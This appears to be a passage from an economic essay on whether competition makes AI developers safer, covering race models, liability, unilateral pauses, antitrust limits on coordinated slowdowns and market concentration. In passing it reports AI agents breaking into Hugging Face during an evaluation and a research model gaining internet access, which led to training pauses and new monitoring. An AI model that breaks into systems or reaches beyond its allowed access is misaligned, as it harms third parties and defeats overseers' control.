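Prices easily meet all four conditions. A developer publishes its rates, the customer pays the bill, rivals charge different amounts, and many businesses can send their requests elsewhere the same day. Other kinds of conduct meet fewer of them, and if even one condition isn't met, the threat of leaving loses most of its effect.

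### What customers will leave over

After price, competition disciplines developers most on reliability. A company whose coding agent breaks its software notices the fault, pays for the repair and can try another model on the same task. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) reports asking makers of AI gadgets what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices. All of them said they could switch with a click. Doctorow adds that many of OpenAI's best customers moved to Claude almost overnight after one major update. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, after several releases that users disliked, also suggests that customers respond to quality.

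Rare failures are harder for customers to punish. Suppose one model makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and another in 1 of every 5,000. A company that runs 1,000 tasks a month would see a mistake about every ten months from the first and every five months from the second, so it would need years to learn which was safer.

Customers can read a developer's data policy but can't see what it does with their data, so they might never find out if it secretly trained on their confidential documents. They do seem to react to what they can see. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention problems, which Anthropic's prospectus discusses, among the reasons for the company's weak quarter. The unpopular releases came at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the data problems contributed.

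Catastrophic risk does not meet the condition that customers bear the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an evaluation group, later investigated. People who used ChatGPT to write emails lost nothing, and there is little sign that they left. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as struggling relative to OpenAI that quarter. Even a disaster that hurt everyone would give customers little reason to switch beforehand, because one customer's departure barely changes the risk.

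Customers have even more trouble punishing a company for its political influence. A bad law harms everyone, and switching to a rival does not repeal it. Rivals also often want the same laws. Suppose a favourable rule is worth $1 billion to the industry and costs $200 million in lobbying to win. A company with 55% of the market would gain $550 million and could pay for the whole campaign, but one with 10% would gain only $100 million and would not. A concentrated industry may therefore lobby more.

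### How rivalry can make developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which competition lowers safety. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

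In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. They call e enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, µ, measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners, and when it is large, skill matters much more.

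Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n),

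with s never above 1. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves safety. A team with many rivals would probably have lost, so extra risk costs it little.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, e. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake it. With e set to 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster.

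| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters most, because a weak, reckless team then rarely beats four others. Risk also usually rises when teams know more about their own or each other's capabilities. But when there is little enmity between teams and skill matters little, it can be safer for them to know everyone's capability than only their own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

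AI developers publish their test scores, so their race is closest to the case in the bottom row. In that case, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, and the average lead is µ/(n+1), which is µ/3 with two teams and µ/6 with five. A close follower that holds down the leader's price therefore also leaves the leader less room for caution.

The model exaggerates how much one race matters. Real developers release a new AI model every few months, and the loser of one round can win the next, so losing is much less bad than a disaster. The model also understates risk-taking, because it assumes that teams count a disaster as a total loss. A company that ignored part of the harm to outsiders would take more risk. Korinek and Vipra accept the basic worry and argue that if AI becomes seriously dangerous, governments may have to give up some of the benefits of competition to keep people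 safe.

### Reputation, liability and demanding customers

Anthropic's founders hoped that rivalry could raise safety instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as ability. There is some evidence that this happens. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

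Rivals can easily match a promise to admit evaluators, though. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of these evaluators to bank supervisors because governments can punish a bank that ignores its supervisors. An evaluator without that backing can warn the public, but most of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers and so can't switch to a competitor.

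Liability could help by making developers pay for the harm they do to outsiders. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in November 2026, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Korinek and Vipra see no strong economic reason to exempt AI from the liability rules and professional standards that apply to human workers, but they note that the law often doesn't specify how those rules apply to AI.

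Even strict liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a $5 billion precaution would remove a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The precaution is worth buying because it prevents an expected $10 billion of harm. But a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value, would avoid only $1.5 billion in expected losses, so it would skip the precaution if it cared only about its shareholders.

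Business customers spend enough to get audits and contractual penalties from developers, and some of what they demand also protects other people. For example, a developer that stops its agents from breaking out of a bank's systems has probably made them less likely to break into other people's systems. But customers mostly ask for protection against harm to themselves. They have little reason to pay for safeguards against their own misuse, and some would prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

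### Can one developer slow down alone?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described an emerging consensus that the industry might soon have to slow down, but that no lab could risk doing so alone. OpenAI nonetheless slowed down on its own twice within three months.

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned run. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring of models at work also adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors. A rival that skipped this monitoring could run about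 a fifth more of the same work for the same money.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access. Days before the pause, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to slow down while its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

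OpenAI's pauses show that a leader under heavy competition can stop for a short time. They are weak evidence that a developer could sustain a long pause, because at the sixfold yearly improvement in methods that Ho and colleagues estimated, a rival's methods get only about 6% better in 11 days. Both followed security problems inside the company, and there is no sign that customers asked for the pauses.

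Anthropic is willing to let evaluators in even if other developers don't, but Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying it will slow down only if the whole industry does. In an earlier essay, quoted by Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the company said that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society time to decide what to do.

That fits the race model, but it is also convenient for the company in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is right about the danger of racing and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he said so. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale two months later, while Altman postponed OpenAI's, saying it had too much safety work to do.

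### Should the leaders be allowed to agree on a pace?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). On September 12, Amodei called for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

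They argue that even if every laboratory would rather slow down together than race, all of them will race if each expects the others to keep going. Felstead points to the 2023 open letter that asked all laboratories to pause for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused.

American antitrust law makes it risky for competing AI developers to agree to a pause. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn agreements to restrict output without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a joint pause could look like one of these. Even a court willing to weigh the benefits and harms might reject safety as a justification, since the Supreme Court refused to let engineers ban competitive bidding to protect the public. Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more believable,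 but they would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Felstead sees little legal risk if each developer decides for itself and the most if they formally agree to stop. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. A law requiring developers to pause would remove most of the problem, because they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

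In a complaint filed on September 18, four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had written that certain safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague then confirmed that talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been going on for weeks. The complaint argues that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). It does not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

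The companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose other ways to structure safety talks. Doctorow argues that the leaders fear competition more than their own models. Because customers can switch easily, each company must keep paying for a better model, and only a truce would let them stop. Doctorow also claims that the companies lose money on every use. Anthropic's 85% margin on serving customers contradicts this, but his argument about a truce doesn't depend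 on that claim.

Leading developers do have a financial incentive to agree to limits. If a pact had let Anthropic halve the compute it used for purposes other than serving customers in the first half of 2026 without losing sales, its operating loss of $0.7 billion would have become a profit of about $2.6 billion. That doesn't prove the leaders are insincere, since a company can benefit from a rule and still be right about the danger, but it is a good reason not to let them write the rule themselves.

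Whether a slowdown would shut out entrants depends on who must obey it. If only the leaders slowed down, followers would catch up and competition would increase. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports a fear that a slowdown would instead strengthen the leaders just as others were catching up. That could happen if the rule stopped everyone at the level of ability the leaders had already reached.

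Rules also burden small developers more when the cost of complying is fixed. A monitoring cost of 20% rises with a developer's size, so it does not single out small firms. Paperwork is a fixed cost, and if it came to $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue but half the revenue of a laboratory earning $100 million. Korinek and Vipra see the same danger for small companies in the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires.

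Developers outside the agreement would limit both its safety benefit and its profits. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down by no more than their companies' lead over China's. Moonshot is only about three months behind, so a pact that slowed the leaders by more than that would let a developer that had not signed it take the lead. If the leading American developers asked for a ban on Chinese models along with their exemption, Doctorow's suspicion would look much more plausible.

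Most of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the competition agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another favoured regulating AI directly, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not protect the public by themselves. Guidance could let companies share test results and warn each other of dangers without discussing prices, customers or release dates. It is safer for a legislature to impose a pause on every developer, because it can set what triggers the pause and when it ends, and it doesn't sell models. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) moves in this direction by proposing principles for legislation.

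### Do several strong firms check each other's power?

Korinek and Vipra expect control of very capable AI to bring political and social power as well as profit, so they want competition policy to limit that power and lower prices.

Competition does limit a developer's power to refuse customers. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, OpenAI had given a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put their competitors at a disadvantage. Developers now release some of their strongest models to selected partners first, often for safety reasons. A company that one developer leaves out can try another whose model is nearly as good, but it would have no such alternative if there were a single leader. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing a rule from public utilities, which must serve similar customers on similar terms.

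Rivals are a weaker check on each other where their interests coincide. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for business customers, yet they endorsed the same plan for pacing AI within hours of each other. Both would also gain if Congress limited their liability or set safety rules that small laboratories couldn't afford to follow. A third strong company would help only if it stood to gain from opposing the other two. Meta might, because it earns most of its money from other businesses, and so might a start-up that couldn't afford to follow the rules.

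The race model, by contrast, suggests that merging the leading teams would usually reduce the pressure to cut corners. But a merger would also put the most capable models under one management, and no rival could then expose that company's mistakes or serve the people it refused. A government could supervise the company, but might find it hard to say no if it depended on the company's models for defence or research.

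Open-weight models spread power more widely than another large company would, because no one can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Safety researchers worry about open-weight models for the same reason. Korinek and Vipra warn that open release would no longer be feasible if models posed severe risks, which may be when concentrated control matters most.
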